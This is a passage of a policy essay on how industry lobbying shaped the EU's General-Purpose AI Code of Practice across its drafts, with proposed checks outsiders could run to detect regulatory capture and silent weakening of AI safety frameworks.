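| Named systemic risks | Cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; manipulation; large-scale discrimination; AI that automates AI research | The first four |
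| Testing by outside experts before release | Sufficient testing of every covered model | Required, with exceptions such as a model similar to one already judged safe |
| Publication | Safety frameworks and reports, without sensitive details | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risks |
| Reassessing a company's framework | Once a year | At least once a year, and sooner if there is reason to doubt it |
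| The AI Office's access to frameworks | Latest version, with details still open | Unredacted text within five business days |

The drafters loosened the first three provisions and tightened the last two. The changes that favoured companies mostly concern which risks they must consider and what the public can see, while the regulator's access improved.

The drafts did not become steadily weaker either. The chairs received 354 responses to the first draft. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published three weeks after that consultation closed, they wrote that they had "expanded the Code's provisions". They also added examples of key performance indicators, which are checkable signs that a company has carried out a measure.

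The drafters removed these indicators from the third draft in March 2025, giving developers more room to decide how to meet the safety aims, according to LexisNexis (2025). The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the drafters' work as streamlining, clarifying and simplifying. There is a fair argument for removing the indicators, since a specific target goes out of date sooner than a general aim, but the AI Office also lost something it could have checked a company against.

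The third draft also moved risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, from the main list to a second list of risks that a developer would deal with only if it found them. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters explained that developers cannot know all the uses that other companies make of their models, so the companies that build products should be responsible. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, objected that the AI Act itself names harmful bias, discrimination and harms to privacy among the risks to consider. Both arguments have some merit, since a developer can't foresee every hiring tool that someone builds on its model but can test the model for bias before anyone uses it.

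Critics attribute the changes to industry influence. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl interviewed insiders and read company lobby papers. They concluded that technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules on advanced AI, as Euronews (2025) reported in April. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to innovation in the EU.

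The two campaign groups found that companies had workshops with the drafters, while other participants could often only react with emojis on an online platform, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. In June, Euronews (2025) reported that the groups planned to complain to the European Ombudsman about alleged conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. The chairs themselves could not have financial interests in the outcome.

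These accounts document industry's efforts far better than anything published about the bank guidance. They show less clearly that those efforts caused the changes, because the drafters had their own reasons for making them and companies did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the Code. *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that industry groups found the Code too restrictive and safety advocates found it too deferential to companies. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, thought lawmakers had secured important protections for fundamental rights and copyright in the final draft.

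A text can annoy companies and still be too weak, so complaints from both sides don't show that the drafters struck the right balance. Industry probably influenced the safety chapter, and more of the concessions than the gains concerned people outside the process. Calling this capture would require better evidence that the public lost overall.

### The case for close contact

These concerns are not a reason to keep companies out. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical knowledge they lack. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. A company that has run an AI agent for a year can tell the drafters which controls its staff ignore. A regulator might otherwise learn this only after an accident.

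Companies may also be more willing to follow a text they helped to write. This matters most for voluntary guidance, because even strict guidance protects people only if companies adopt it. The EU's drafters needed signatures, so they had to weigh each demand against the chance that a developer would refuse to sign. That need also gives companies leverage, since threatening not to sign is most effective while the text can still be changed.

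Regulators who depend on companies for knowledge find it hard to judge those companies' advice. *Law Proofing the Future* notes that capture is more likely where innovation is fast, industry knows much more than the regulator, and a few companies hold most of the resources, all of which apply to frontier AI. Companies' advice can also be accurate but incomplete. The 2011 bank guidance warned that people who use a model are less inclined to question results that favour them. Likewise, companies will report a burdensome passage in guidance but have little reason to mention one that is too lenient.

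Industry does sometimes tighten its own rules. The payment card council, which the large card networks founded, added 64 requirements in version 4.0 of its security standard. Card networks and banks suffer when a shop loses customers' card numbers, so they gain from stricter rules for the rest of the industry. The council's later concession to small merchants also fits the networks' interests, since they need shops to accept cards.

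The example suggests that a group on AI agents should include companies that would lose money when agents fail. Insurers, and hospitals or banks that buy agents, would have a commercial reason to oppose lenient guidance. A group made up only of developers would depend more on its members' goodwill.

### Checks that outsiders could run

The simplest check is to compare each edition with the previous one and classify every substantive change as stricter, looser or neutral. Publishers could make this easy by issuing a marked-up copy, but someone independent should classify the changes, because a change log is not always complete. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of the safety frameworks that AI developers write for themselves, separates the weakening that companies announced from the weakening they did not.

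Anthropic announced that it had removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally, and explained why. OpenAI added a footnote saying that models adapted from an existing model below its "High" risk threshold would ordinarily need no further safety measures, but its list of twelve changes did not mention the footnote. One company also weakened its commitment on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, by replacing a promise that they "will" be updated with one that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". A reader who relied on the companies' own summaries would have missed some of these changes.

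Outsiders would also need a record of who proposed each change, who employs them, and why the group accepted or rejected it. The power grid's standards body, NERC, publishes something close to this in its replies to comments. The record should also cover meetings held before the first draft, given Lall's argument about early access.

Suppose a group makes 50 substantive changes to its guidance on AI agents. Thirty loosen it, 10 tighten it and 10 are neutral. Companies proposed 100 changes and got 40 of them, while consumer groups proposed 20 and got two. The success rates of 40% and 10% would justify questions, but companies may have made more practical suggestions. An outsider could read the reasons for the 30 looser changes and see how many rest on evidence, such as a trial in which a control didn't work.

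The outsider should also look at similar guidance written without a standing group. If bank regulators, the FDA and the group all loosened their guidance in the same year, a change of government would be a more likely cause than the group's membership. If only the group loosened its guidance, its membership would deserve a closer look.

Finally, the regulator should be able to refuse a text, and outsiders should be able to see whether it ever does. The Treasury has to approve Britain's money-laundering guidance, and FERC ordered NERC to fill a gap in its intrusion standard that no company had pointed out. If a regulator approves every edition unchanged for ten years, the drafters may be excellent or the regulator may not be reading closely. Publishing the group's draft beside the approved version would help outsiders judge, particularly if the regulator had to explain in writing why it accepted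 each looser provision. This check works only if the regulator wants to use its power, and the White House has told AI companies that they should police themselves.
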